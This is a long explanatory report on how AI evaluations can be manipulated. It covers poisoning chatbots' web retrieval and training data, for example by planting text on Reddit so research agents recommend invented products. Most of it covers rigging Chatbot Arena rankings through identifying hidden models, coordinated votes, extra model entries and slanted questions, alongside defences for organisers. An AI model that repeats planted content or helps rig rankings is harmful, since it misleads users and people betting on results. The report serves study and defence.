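However, the questions can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 21 answers that supported a false claim had come from NewsGuard's five questions, the rate for those questions would have been 13%, well below 33%. Scoring probably accounts for some of the rest, since Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard failed to separate answers that repeated a false claim from answers that flagged it as false. NewsGuard didn't publish its full questions or scoring rules, so outsiders can't check how much this mattered. The chatbots and their search results may also have changed between the two tests.

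Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, which are topics on which credible sources have published little or nothing. Researchers first used the term for search engines. If someone asks about a supposed secret laboratory that only Pravda sites have named, a search will find no better source. On a well-known claim, the same sites compete with news agencies and fact-checkers. If this explanation is right, most users would rarely see Pravda material, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject.

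The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't rule out a deliberate campaign. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared across all kinds of questions. But a campaign might succeed only where there are no competing sources, which would produce the same pattern. People can also create a data void on purpose, for example by inventing a story that no one else has written about. The study suggests that the flood had little effect on ordinary questions in April 2025, though 13 questions in English are a small sample and Alyukov and colleagues call the study preliminary.

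### From one web page to a crowded forum

One person can fill a data void. In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, put a page on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and got ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to recognise his supposed talent, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Gizmodo also noted that almost nobody searched for the topic, which makes it easy for one page to dominate. Google later changed its spam policy to explicitly mention attempts to manipulate AI answers, eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports. Google said the change only clarified rules it already enforced.

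Popular topics can be vulnerable too, because an attacker can add text to a page that already ranks well. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines AI systems that run many web searches and write a report with citations. Across 176 questions on subjects such as antivirus software and restaurants, 17% to 23% of the pages that three open systems retrieved came from sites where the public can post, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Some pages came up for many different questions.

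The researchers inserted false text into the search results on their way to the AI system, so they never posted anything on the live web. In one example, a single sentence on a Reddit page praised an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin, Texas, and the AI's report recommended the restaurant. The chance of such a recommendation is

P(recommendation) = P(search returns the page) × P(recommendation, if the page is returned).

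The table gives the results of adding about 13 words to one page.

| System | Search returned the page | Report named the invented product, if returned | Report named it, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

How often the systems made a false recommendation depended heavily on the subject. When search returned the altered page, they recommended an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an unknown cryptocurrency in at most 30%. In a broader test with 460 questions about supplements, one system recommended a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports. Search returned the altered page less often in that test because the questions were more varied.

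These figures may overstate the danger on the live web, since moderators can delete a false comment before a search engine finds it. The researchers didn't measure how often that happens. They also couldn't run the attack on commercial systems without publishing false text. However, 12% of Gemini Deep Research's citations pointed to sites where the public can post.

Real companies appear to be trying something similar. In June 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, said sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were flooding it with posts meant for AI chatbots to pick up. They banned new posts on both subjects, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. A moderator later described an example in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. A user who seemed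 to be asking for advice about cholesterol posted screenshots from an app, then added a link to it once the thread had attracted comments. The moderator believed the app's makers had started the thread and used bots to write some of the comments.

This is evidence that people tried to change chatbots' answers, but neither the moderators nor 404 Media showed that the posts had done so. Reddit said it had 20 years of experience removing manipulated content and would ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them. By July it was using its own AI against such marketing, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026).

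Retrieval is the route most likely to affect an evaluation while it is still running. If campaigners fill local forums with the wrong voting deadline, a chatbot that searches the web may repeat it to honest participants and fail the test. Participants could accidentally cause the same problem by posting screenshots of wrong answers on a page the chatbot later finds.

### Later training data

Developers also train new models on text from the web and sometimes on users' conversations. Influencing a model through its training data is slow, but one set of pages can influence models from several companies, and deleting the pages later doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

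A small number of documents may be enough. Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, which found that the success of such poisoning depends on the number of malicious examples rather than their share of the training data. If this holds generally, a campaign would not have to grow as developers train on more text.

It is hard to tell from a chatbot's answers whether the Pravda network has influenced its training. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used no Pravda link. The model may have learned the claim in training, found it on another site or gone along with the wording of the question. Testing the same model with web search off would rule out retrieval but wouldn't show where in the training data a claim came from.

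### What an organiser can do

An organiser can block or at least detect most of these effects. The strongest protection against retraining is a frozen snapshot, which must include the system prompt because a developer can change a chatbot's behaviour without touching the weights, as OpenAI did on a Sunday night in April 2025. Freezing doesn't remove anything false that the model learned earlier, and the public may be using a different version by the time the organiser publishes the results.

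Starting new chats with memory turned off keeps saved notes out of the test, but people who use their own accounts may forget to turn memory off or choose to leave it on. A test without memory also misses problems that regular users may face. OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

For web search, the simplest precaution is to log every page the chatbot receives, with the text and the time. If answers change halfway through the test, the organiser can check whether a new page or comment caused the change. Commercial chatbots usually show the pages they cite but not everything they retrieved, so the log may be incomplete. A stricter option is to save a set of pages in advance and give every model the same set. New posts then can't affect the test, but false text already on the pages stays in. Saved pages also go out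 of date, and the test no longer measures how well each chatbot searches.

Filtering out suspicious pages is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues tried three automatic methods for detecting unnatural text, and all did poorly. The planted text was slightly more fluent than genuine posts, so a filter that removed odd-looking text would have tended to remove the genuine ones. Blocking all sites where the public can post stopped the attack and lowered the average quality score in one system only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers warn that this score may not capture the loss of first-hand experience and community knowledge. Reading the finished reports does little to reveal the attack, because a report with one planted recommendation closely resembles a normal report on the same question.

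The organiser can also ask the developer not to train on votes, ratings and conversations from the evaluation until it ends. Outsiders cannot easily check that the developer complies. If the developer uses the data afterwards, the agreement only delays the problem, and the next round needs new questions. Developers may not want a longer ban, since access to this data is one reason they take part in an arena.

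Finally, the organiser can ask a set of control questions before and after the evaluation, each many times in new chats. If p₁ and p₂ are the error rates before and after, and the organiser collects n independent answers to one question each time, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong voting deadline in 10 of 200 chats before the evaluation and 24 of 200 afterwards. The error rate rose by 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.4 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

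The cause could be a campaign, a routine update or a change in the search engine, and the comparison doesn't show which. The organiser can narrow it down by asking the same questions with search turned off and asking them of a frozen snapshot. If errors rise only when search is on, the organiser can look for the cause in the log of retrieved pages. If they rise with search and memory off, but only in the live version, the developer has probably changed the model or its system prompt.

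Control questions work only if they cover the subject a campaign targets. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, the model's score on a broad knowledge test barely changed as it learned to accept the invented animal. An organiser worried about false voting deadlines therefore needs control questions about voting deadlines, and must keep them private so campaigners can't avoid them.

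## How many coordinated votes does it take to move a ranking?

In simulations based on Arena's past votes, a few hundred hostile votes were often enough to move a model one place, and about 3,000 moved a model from fifth place to first. The number needed depends on how close the neighbouring models are, how many honest votes the board already has, and how well the hostile voters can recognise the model they want to help. None of the researchers cited below tried to change the live ranking.

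### What hiding the names does

Suppose a group wants to promote a model called T. If its members can't tell which answer came from T, their votes are no use. They can only guess, so about half their votes in T's battles go to T and half to its opponents, and the two halves cancel out. If they can pick out T's answer with probability q, then n votes in T's battles give it, on average,

n(2q − 1)

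more wins than losses. For 1,000 votes, the net gain is zero if q is 50%, 200 if it is 60%, and 900 if it is 95%.

Hiding models' names is weak protection because attackers can often identify a model from its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, researchers from Google and several universities recognised a target model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. *Leaderboard Hacking* tested two other techniques. The one for open models was right more than 80% of the time for most of the models tested. It couldn't be used on OpenAI's models, where a simpler technique was right only 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

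The 95% figure comes from a test in which half the answers were the target's. On a board with 129 models, T appears in only 2 of every 129 battles, or about 16 in 1,000. If the technique misses 5% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it flags about 15 battles in 1,000 correctly and about 49 wrongly. Most of the votes meant for T would then go to other models, but they would be spread over so many that they would do T little harm.

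### Votes and interactions

The same researchers used 1,670,250 real votes to estimate how many hostile votes an attacker would need to move a ranking. They added simulated votes to these and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 interactions, counting each question sent to the arena as an interaction whether or not a vote followed. The simulated attacker recognised the target model with 95% accuracy and didn't vote when it failed to recognise the target.

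| Change in the target's rank | Hostile votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needed about 66 interactions per vote to lift the fifth-placed model to first, because the arena seldom showed that model. With 129 models, a given model should appear in about one battle in 65, which is almost the same ratio. This similarity suggests that the count of 3,127 votes leaves out those cast on false alarms, so the attacker may have cast more votes than the table shows.

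For a campaign, the interactions are probably a bigger obstacle than the votes. A program that sent one question a minute, day and night, would need 143 days to reach 206,000. A larger group could finish sooner but would still leave a long record of questions without votes.

The number of votes needed also varied by rank. The fifth-placed model needed 322 votes to reach fourth place but 2,367 to reach third. The researchers note that the third-placed model had 77,509 votes, more than any other in the top five, and that models with many votes are often harder to displace. The score gap must matter too. At the bottom of the board, where models had fewer votes, climbing a few places took about 30% as many hostile votes on average.

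A new model has few votes, even if it ranks near the top, so coordinated votes move its score more. Suppose a model has won half of 5,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Another 100 wins raise its score by about 7 points, if the opponents' scores stay fixed. If it had 50,000 votes, the same 100 wins would add only 0.7 points.

Arenas also show new models more often, to collect votes on them quickly. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) report sending 100 questions to Chatbot Arena in October 2024. Two Yi-Lightning models, released two days later, together wrote 20% of the answers, so each appeared in up to one battle in five. At that rate, a campaign for one of them would have needed about five interactions per vote instead of 66, though 100 battles give only a rough estimate.

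### Votes in other models' battles

Coordinated voters can change the rank of the model they favour by voting on matchups between two other models, because the Bradley–Terry method calculates all the scores together.

Suppose model T has been compared only with model C and has won 60 of 100 votes. Its rival R has been compared only with model D and has also won 60 of 100. C and D have each won 50 of the 100 votes between them, so their scores are equal. T is 70 points above C and R is 70 points above D, so T and R are tied. Now a group casts 20 votes for C against D, which makes the tally 70 to 50 and puts C 58 points ahead of D. T is still 70 points above C, and R is still 70 points above D, so T now leads R by 58 points even though nobody has cast a new vote on either of them.

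In a real arena, each model has been compared with many others, so each vote has far less effect. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* measured this effect by adding simulated votes to about 1.7 million real ones. In one simulation, Microsoft's Phi-3-small rose 15 places after about 27,000 hostile votes. When the added votes followed the normal voting pattern, the model rose one place.

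The researchers also compared strategies, using 20,000 added votes and several targets. Attackers who voted only in the target's own battles raised it by four places on average, while those who voted in every battle raised it by about ten. In a further test, voting in every battle still raised the target by five or six places when it never appeared in any of them. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place.

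These totals count every battle as a vote, so 27,000 should be compared with the 206,000 interactions in the earlier simulation, not the 3,127 votes. The tasks also differed, since in one set of tests the target started in 92nd place, and lower-ranked models usually have fewer votes. An attacker who uses every battle has to recognise every model, not just the target. When the attackers couldn't identify the models in half the battles, the gain fell from about ten places to between four and six.

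*Leaderboard Hacking* repeated this kind of experiment on a smaller set of about 100,000 votes across 55 models. The researchers added up to 10,000 hostile votes for each target and assumed the attacker knew which models were answering. They tried one strategy that recalculated the ranking before each vote to find the choice that most helped the attack, and another that followed a simple rule and needed no calculation.

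| Strategy | Largest rise | Models that could rise more than ten places | Models that could reach the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate before each vote | 20 places | 23 of 55 | 8 |
| Follow a simple rule | 15 places | 21 of 55 | 15 |

Small rises took far fewer votes than large ones. Many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 hostile votes, or under 2% of the total. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had taken part in more battles.

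The best predictor of how far a model could rise was the number of rivals within 50 points above it. A small gain in score can move a model past several closely clustered rivals, but the same gain may not change its rank if the next model is far ahead. A rise of 20 places can therefore reflect a fairly small change in score.

### Larger boards

More honest votes make a ranking harder to move, but the number of hostile votes needed grows only roughly in proportion. *Leaderboard Hacking* varied the size of its vote record from 25% to 200% of the original while keeping hostile votes at about 10%, and the largest rises stayed roughly the same.

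The two-model arena described earlier scaled in the same way, because Bradley–Terry scores depend on the proportions of wins and losses. The larger records came from resampling existing votes, so the experiment partly confirms this property of the formula. It couldn't test what happens when a real leaderboard gains new models and different voters.

Arena's main text board has more than 5 million votes. If 2% were still enough to gain two or three places, a campaign would need up to 100,000 votes. That figure is an extrapolation, because the text board is at least 25 times larger than the largest record in the experiment.

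The real number could be higher or lower. A newly listed model has few votes even if the board has many, so a campaign might move it with far fewer than 100,000. The live board also has about 300 models, and if their scores are closer together than those of the 55 in the experiment, moving up one place takes fewer points. But with 300 models and equal exposure, a given model appears in only one battle in 150, which would raise the number of votes needed. The original figure of 2,000 votes applies more directly to Arena's smaller boards, such as those for coding and search, which have around 100,000 votes each.

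### Careless voters

Some bad votes come from people who aren't trying to promote a particular model. Zhao and colleagues took a public record of about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models and gave 10% of them random outcomes, as if visitors had clicked without reading. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five places and one stayed where it was.

Random votes pull every result towards an even split. A model that wins 64% of its votes against an opponent has a lead of about 100 points. If 10% of those votes become random, its share drops to 62.6% and its lead to about 90 points. Leads over other opponents shrink too, so models that are far apart usually keep their order. Closely rated models can change places, depending on which votes are random.

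When the researchers made 10% of the votes hostile instead, all three models moved up, one by four places, another by seven and the third by about ten. Coordinated votes have more effect than careless ones because they all push in the same direction.

Nobody knows what share of Arena's voters are careless, so Zhao and colleagues assumed 10%. They found that even careful people can disagree about open-ended questions. Four computer science students with clear guidelines and unlimited time had very low agreement when they judged answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. An organiser therefore can't treat an unusual vote as proof of carelessness or bad faith.

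### How close first and second place can be

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) at MIT and IBM changed Chatbot Arena's leader by removing two votes. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 in second place had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Without those losses, the GPT-4 version moved into first place.

Such upsets have an unusually large effect on the scores because, in the Bradley–Terry model, a vote's effect is proportional to the difference between the result and the predicted probability. If a model should beat a weak opponent 80% of the time, a loss lowers its score about four times as much as a win raises it. Removing two such losses raises the score about as much as adding three wins against equally strong opponents, so the gap between first and second place must have been tiny.

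The table shows how many results the researchers had to remove to change the leader in several records.

| Record | Results removed | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
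| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the basketball data, removing 17 games would change the top team because two teams had almost equal records. This doesn't mean the NBA would be that easy to rig. Similarly, the Chatbot Arena result measures how close the top two models were.

Huang and colleagues credit MT-bench's design for its better result. But MT-bench also had only six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, came from different companies, whereas Chatbot Arena's top two came from the same one. A bigger quality gap between models could explain much of the difference, and the study can't separate this from the effect of the judges.

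### What someone could gain

Developers can use a high rank for publicity. Zhao and colleagues note that Google's chief scientist cited a model's Chatbot Arena results as a sign that its release had succeeded.

Prediction markets also give outsiders a financial stake in the rankings. On sites such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* specifies that the Chatbot Arena leaderboard settles the bet. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* lists Polymarket's rules, under which the company in first place on the same leaderboard wins. Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025* offered a similar contract.

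Polymarket's monthly market had $36.3 million in trades in December 2025 but only $4.2 million in October 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). Kalshi's had about $97,000 that October. Trading volume overstates what a manipulator could win, because the same contract can change hands many times and a large order pushes up the price.

Suppose someone holds N contracts and a campaign raises their chance of paying out from p₀ to p₁. The average gain in dollars, before the cost of the campaign, is

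N(p₁ − p₀).

Castle, a company that sells bot detection, gives the example of a campaign that raises the chance of a win from 20% to 70%, which would be worth $25,000 on 50,000 contracts. The campaign would have to cost less than that to be profitable, but it wouldn't have to guarantee a win.

The wording of the bet affects how far a campaign would have to move the scores. On November 24, 2026, three Google models led Arena's text board. Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,539 points, Gemini 4 Argon 1,528 and Gemini 4 Neon 1,523. Kalshi's contracts name a single model, so a gain of just over 11 points for Argon would have changed the winner. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning 51.6% of votes between the two models. Polymarket's contracts name a company, so Google would have won either way. Another company's best model would have had to gain at least 16 points on Carbon for that company to win.

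Both markets also announce when they will check the leaderboard. For the December 2026 contracts, DeFi Rate gives the times as 10 a.m. Eastern Time on December 31 for Kalshi and noon for Polymarket. Votes cast just before the deadline get no extra weight in the Bradley–Terry calculation, but a late burst leaves Arena less time to investigate. Under Kalshi's terms, later corrections to the leaderboard don't change the contract's result.

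Something similar may have happened with music. According to Castle, a song briefly reached the top of Spotify's daily US chart in June 2026, and Kalshi settled a market on that result. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. Castle says there is no public proof connecting the streams to the bet.

### Whether anyone has tried

Chatbot Arena's statement that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings dates from January 2025, so it doesn't cover the period since.

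Zhao and colleagues came closest to a live test when they used a program to send 100 questions to Chatbot Arena and submit votes despite the site's bot detection. They voted only for ties to avoid contaminating the results, so they weren't trying to move the ranking. The test shows that in October 2024 software could get past the checks made at the time of voting. It doesn't show whether those votes counted, because Chatbot Arena also looked for suspicious users afterwards.

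Later work has added warnings but little direct evidence. Castle (2026) described Arena as a possible target for people betting on the result, but cited only simulations and a small, informal test of whether answers from different companies looked different. *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026) did not attack the live rankings, for ethical reasons, and called for tests of how such attacks would work there.

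The simulations may make an attack look easier than it is, because the simulated attackers generally didn't have to get past bot detection, login requirements or vote limits. Chatbot Arena already had some of these defences and strengthened them after the researchers reported the problem in 2024. But some attackers may be more capable than the simulated ones. A developer trying to promote its own model knows far more about it than an outsider does and would probably recognise its answers more easily.

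A campaign large enough to change a ranking could be hard to detect in the published data. In the simulation, moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, fewer than one in 2,000 of the votes on that leaderboard. The 45,000 interactions needed to cast those votes would be easier to notice, but the published voting data omits interactions that don't end in a vote. Arena can look for them in its own logs, while outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes.

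## Can a campaign bias the result when every vote is honest?

A campaign can bias a ranking even if every vote is honest, because the ranking also depends on which questions people ask and which models developers enter. In strategic prompting, participants ask mainly questions that suit a favoured model and then vote honestly. In strategic nomination, someone enters extra models to raise another model's rank. Neither tactic requires anyone to recognise which model wrote an answer, so hiding the models' names doesn't prevent either one.

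### Why a third candidate can change the winner

In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. Suppose 100 voters choose between A and B, and B wins by 60 to 40. Then C enters. B's 60 supporters rank the candidates B, A, C, while A's 40 supporters rank them A, C, B.

| Candidate | Points from B's 60 supporters | Points from A's 40 supporters | Total |
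|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| B | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A now wins, although no voter has changed their preference between A and B. B's supporters rank C last, which adds one point each to A and B. A's supporters rank C between A and B, which adds a point only to A.

The same reversal happens in an arena that uses the Bradley–Terry model. If each of the 100 voters compares every pair once, A loses to B 40 to 60 but beats C 100 to 0, and B beats C 60 to 40. B leads A by 70 rating points before C enters, but once C is included, the best-fitting scores put A 53 points ahead of B. That lead corresponds to A beating B 58% of the time, although B won 60 of their 100 comparisons.

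This happens because the best-fitting scores make each model's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If every pair has met equally often, the model with the most wins has the highest score, as it would under the Borda count, which ranks candidates by total wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this link in 2024, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates the proof. Hays and colleagues warn that the score and Borda rankings may differ when some pairs meet more often than others, as they do in a real arena. Arenas can partly correct for this by giving more weight to votes on rarely compared pairs.

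### Entering extra models

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, researchers tested strategic nomination on the same record of about 100,000 votes they had used to study false votes. For each of the 55 models, they looked for the model whose copies would help it most. They added as many as ten copies, assuming each would have the same wins and losses as the original. The largest rise was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, but rises of one to seven places were more typical.

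A campaign gains most by copying a model that loses to the campaign's favourite but beats the favourite's rivals, as C does in the election. The average model in the record took part in about 3,600 battles, so ten copies would add roughly 36,000. The campaign wouldn't have to cast those votes itself, because an arena's ordinary visitors vote on new models.

A real campaign would face obstacles that the simulation left out. It would need a model that performs like the one it wants to copy, which is easy if the original is free to download and hard if it belongs to a rival. The arena would also have to accept all ten entries. And because the researchers reused existing results, any lucky wins in the original's record appeared ten more times, so fresh votes would probably give less extreme results.

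Ordinary model entries can have a similar effect even when nobody plans it. The researchers compared rankings with and without each family of models, such as Anthropic's Claude models, and found that a family's presence could move an unrelated model as many as four places up or down. Removing the same number of battles at random accounted for some of these shifts but not all.

The choice of pairings can also bias the result. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, added comparisons to a record of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes and had the higher-rated model win each added comparison. Nine well-chosen comparisons were enough to change the leader. On two other Arena boards, for questions about images and for web design, the leader did not change even when they added 5% more comparisons. Visitors to an arena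 can't choose the pairings, so this mainly matters to organisers whose top models are nearly tied.

### Limiting or discounting extra entries

The simplest defence is to limit how many similar models can be entered at once, but an organiser may be unable to recognise them. Hays and colleagues point out that arenas often lack access to a model's weights, that comparing outputs may take too much computation or data, and that a developer can disguise a copy with small changes. A strict limit would also exclude some honest entries, since developers often release several versions of a model that differ in price or speed.

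Another defence is to change how the arena counts wins. The harmonic version of the Borda count, also called the Dowdall system, gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, so adding a candidate near the bottom of a ballot has less effect. In the invented election, B gets 60 + 40/3, or about 73.3 points, and A gets 40 + 60/2, or 70, so B wins again. But if B had beaten A by only 55 to 45, A would have won the harmonic count by 72.5 to 70.

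Among Pacific island countries, Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count in some elections, and Nauru uses the harmonic version. According to research cited in *Leaderboard Hacking*, strategic voting and nomination have worked in Kiribati but seem much less effective in Nauru.

An arena can't use the harmonic count directly, because its voters never rank all the models. The researchers instead ranked the models by how many rivals each one beat head to head. They then multiplied the wins of the model at rank r by

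(1 − β) + β/r

and fitted the Bradley–Terry model as usual. The setting β controls the strength of the change. If β = 0, every win counts fully. If β = 0.75, a win by the top model still counts fully, but a win by the tenth-ranked model counts as about a third of a win.

The table shows how far strategic nomination could raise a model at each setting. The last column gives the approximate number of the 1,485 pairs whose order differs from the ordinary ranking before any manipulation.

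| β | Largest rise | Average best rise | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 0 |
| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.74 places | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places | 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 40 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 110 |

The researchers preferred 0.75, which cut the largest rise from 15 places to 8 but slightly increased the average rise. An organiser who also cares about small rises might prefer 0.5, which reduced both figures and changed the original ranking less. Full harmonic weighting greatly increased the average rise. The researchers tested these settings on one record and only against strategic nomination, so the best value for another arena could differ.

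### Copies that get lucky

A developer can also benefit from entering several copies of its own best model, even if all voters have the same tastes. Each copy collects its own votes, and one may get a higher score than the others by luck. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters k copies and there are n developers in total, its chance becomes

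k / (k + n − 1).

With five copies, the chance is 5/14, or about 36%.

A copy also changes the competition that every other model faces, which can help or hurt the developer who submitted it. Hays and colleagues proved that this effect becomes small when there are many models and votes. To estimate the overall benefit of a copy, they simulated new votes, treating Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as each model's true quality. In these simulations, some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy.

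The gains were largest on boards such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average. They were much smaller on the main text board, and the very best and worst models gained almost nothing. More votes reduce this problem because chance affects the results less. But they don't remove it in the A, B and C election, where the voters really disagree. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, strategic nomination worked at least as well on larger simulated records as on smaller ones.

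Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank to remove the advantage of copying. Each developer must rank its own models before seeing the results. The arena then calculates scores as usual, but lowers the score of any model that outscores one its developer ranked higher.

Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model whose true score is 1500, and by chance one scores 1508 and the other 1492. Under the ordinary rules, the developer's best score is 1508. Under the new rule, it keeps 1508 only if it ranked the lucky copy first. If it ranked the other copy first, both get 1492. Since the developer can't know which copy will be lucky, it does no better on average than with one entry.

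The rule doesn't require testing whether two models are copies, and it can make the scores more accurate. If developers rank their models correctly, the largest error in any score can't increase. In simulations, the rule improved the overall ranking even when developers made some mistakes, but made it worse when their rankings were very inaccurate.

Developers may have reasons to rank their own models in the wrong order. A company with a strong private model and a slightly weaker downloadable one might mainly want to lead the list of downloadable models. It might then rank the weaker model first so that an unlucky score for the private model can't pull the weaker one down. Applying the rule separately within each published list removes this incentive, but the same two models may then appear in a different order on different lists.

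Hays and colleagues also describe a version that ignores the developer's ranking when there are enough votes to separate two models clearly. All these versions assume developers enter their models at the same time. If a developer can enter copies one after another, it can wait for each result and rank the next copy above the earlier ones until one does well. A developer can also test many variants privately and choose which one to enter in the public contest. Hays and colleagues say this gives the developer no advantage from luck as long as the public ranking uses only new votes.

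### Asking questions that suit a model

Strategic prompting works because most models are better at some things than others. Suppose a model wins 80% of its battles in Hungarian and 45% in all other languages. If Hungarian makes up a share h of the questions, its overall win rate is

0.80h + 0.45(1 − h).

The table starts with 10,000 questions, 500 of them in Hungarian, and adds only Hungarian ones.

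| Share in Hungarian | Questions added | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 46.8% |
| 10% | 556 | 48.5% |
| 20% | 1,875 | 52.0% |
| 30% | 3,571 | 55.5% |

The model goes from losing most of its battles to winning most. If its opponents are all equally strong, its score rises by about 61 points, slightly more than the gap between first and twentieth place on Arena when Hays and colleagues wrote. Changing the mix of questions by the same amount on a board with 5 million votes would take about 1.8 million extra questions. It would take far fewer for a newly listed model, as with false votes.

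Honest votes can help a campaign as much as false ones. If a group votes honestly in 1,000 of the model's Hungarian battles, the model gets 800 wins and 200 losses on average. It would get the same result from a group that always tries to vote for it but recognises its answers only 80% of the time.

For each model, *Leaderboard Hacking* added up to 10,000 votes in the language where that model ranked highest. It drew these votes at random from existing ones, so each vote kept its original winner. The largest rise was 15 places, and some ranks moved after as few as 500 added votes.

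| Model | Language | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reka Core | Hungarian | 33rd | 18th |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Croatian | 38th | 23rd |
| Phi-3-medium | Scots | 46th | 32nd |

These results probably overstate the effect of asking new questions. The researchers included any language with at least 20 battles, so a model might rank first in a language because of a few lucky wins. Adding thousands of copies of those battles turns that luck into a large advantage, while new questions would tend to correct the ranking. Models also tended to rise further when their best language had fewer battles, which fits this explanation.

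Combining the two methods had a larger effect in some cases. In one extreme case, a model rose 45 places on the 55-model board after the researchers added ten copies of a helpful model and then votes in a favourable language. Only nine models rose more than ten places.

Other studies confirm that rankings vary by subject and language. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted about 136,000 Arena votes by topic in *Who Defines "Best"?*. Minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 battles and lost 30. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

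*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings across language families in a similar record. The top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average, and Grok-4 came last of 52 models in the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some of this variation may be noise, because the researchers accepted groups with as few as 50 votes, or only about two battles per model.

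### Weighting groups of questions

An organiser can give each group of questions a fixed weight so that a surge in one language doesn't change the result. If Hungarian always counts for 5%, the model in the example has a win rate of 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 45%, or 46.8%, no matter how many Hungarian questions arrive. The extra votes only make the Hungarian result more precise.

Giving more weight to rarely compared pairs of models, as some arenas do, doesn't solve this problem. That adjustment balances how often models are compared, but most comparisons for every pair could still use Hungarian prompts.

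*Leaderboard Hacking* suggests weighting the groups equally, but the result then depends on how the organiser defines them. With two groups, Hungarian and everything else, the model's win rate would be 62.5%, higher than it was with the flood. With 40 groups, one per language, Hungarian would count for only 2.5% of the result.

Equal weights also make small groups attractive targets for false votes. If a board has 100,000 votes and weights 40 languages equally, each vote in a language with 100 votes counts 25 times as much as it would without weighting. An organiser can reduce this risk by combining small languages or setting a minimum number of votes, but combining languages can hide a surge in one of them.

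A campaign can also concentrate on a topic that the groups don't separate. When *Leaderboard Hacking* replaced languages with four features of a question, such as whether it involved mathematics or creativity, models still rose by up to 14 places. An organiser who weights votes only by language would miss this. Finer groups would catch more cases, but each would have fewer votes. Jung and colleagues chose 400 topics as a compromise, because smaller topics gave less certain results.

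Some methods avoid fixed groups by making similar questions share their weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) gives mathematical rules for doing this, so that submitting many near-copies adds little influence. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of a popular test question, how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". Under such a method, those versions together might count for little more than one question.

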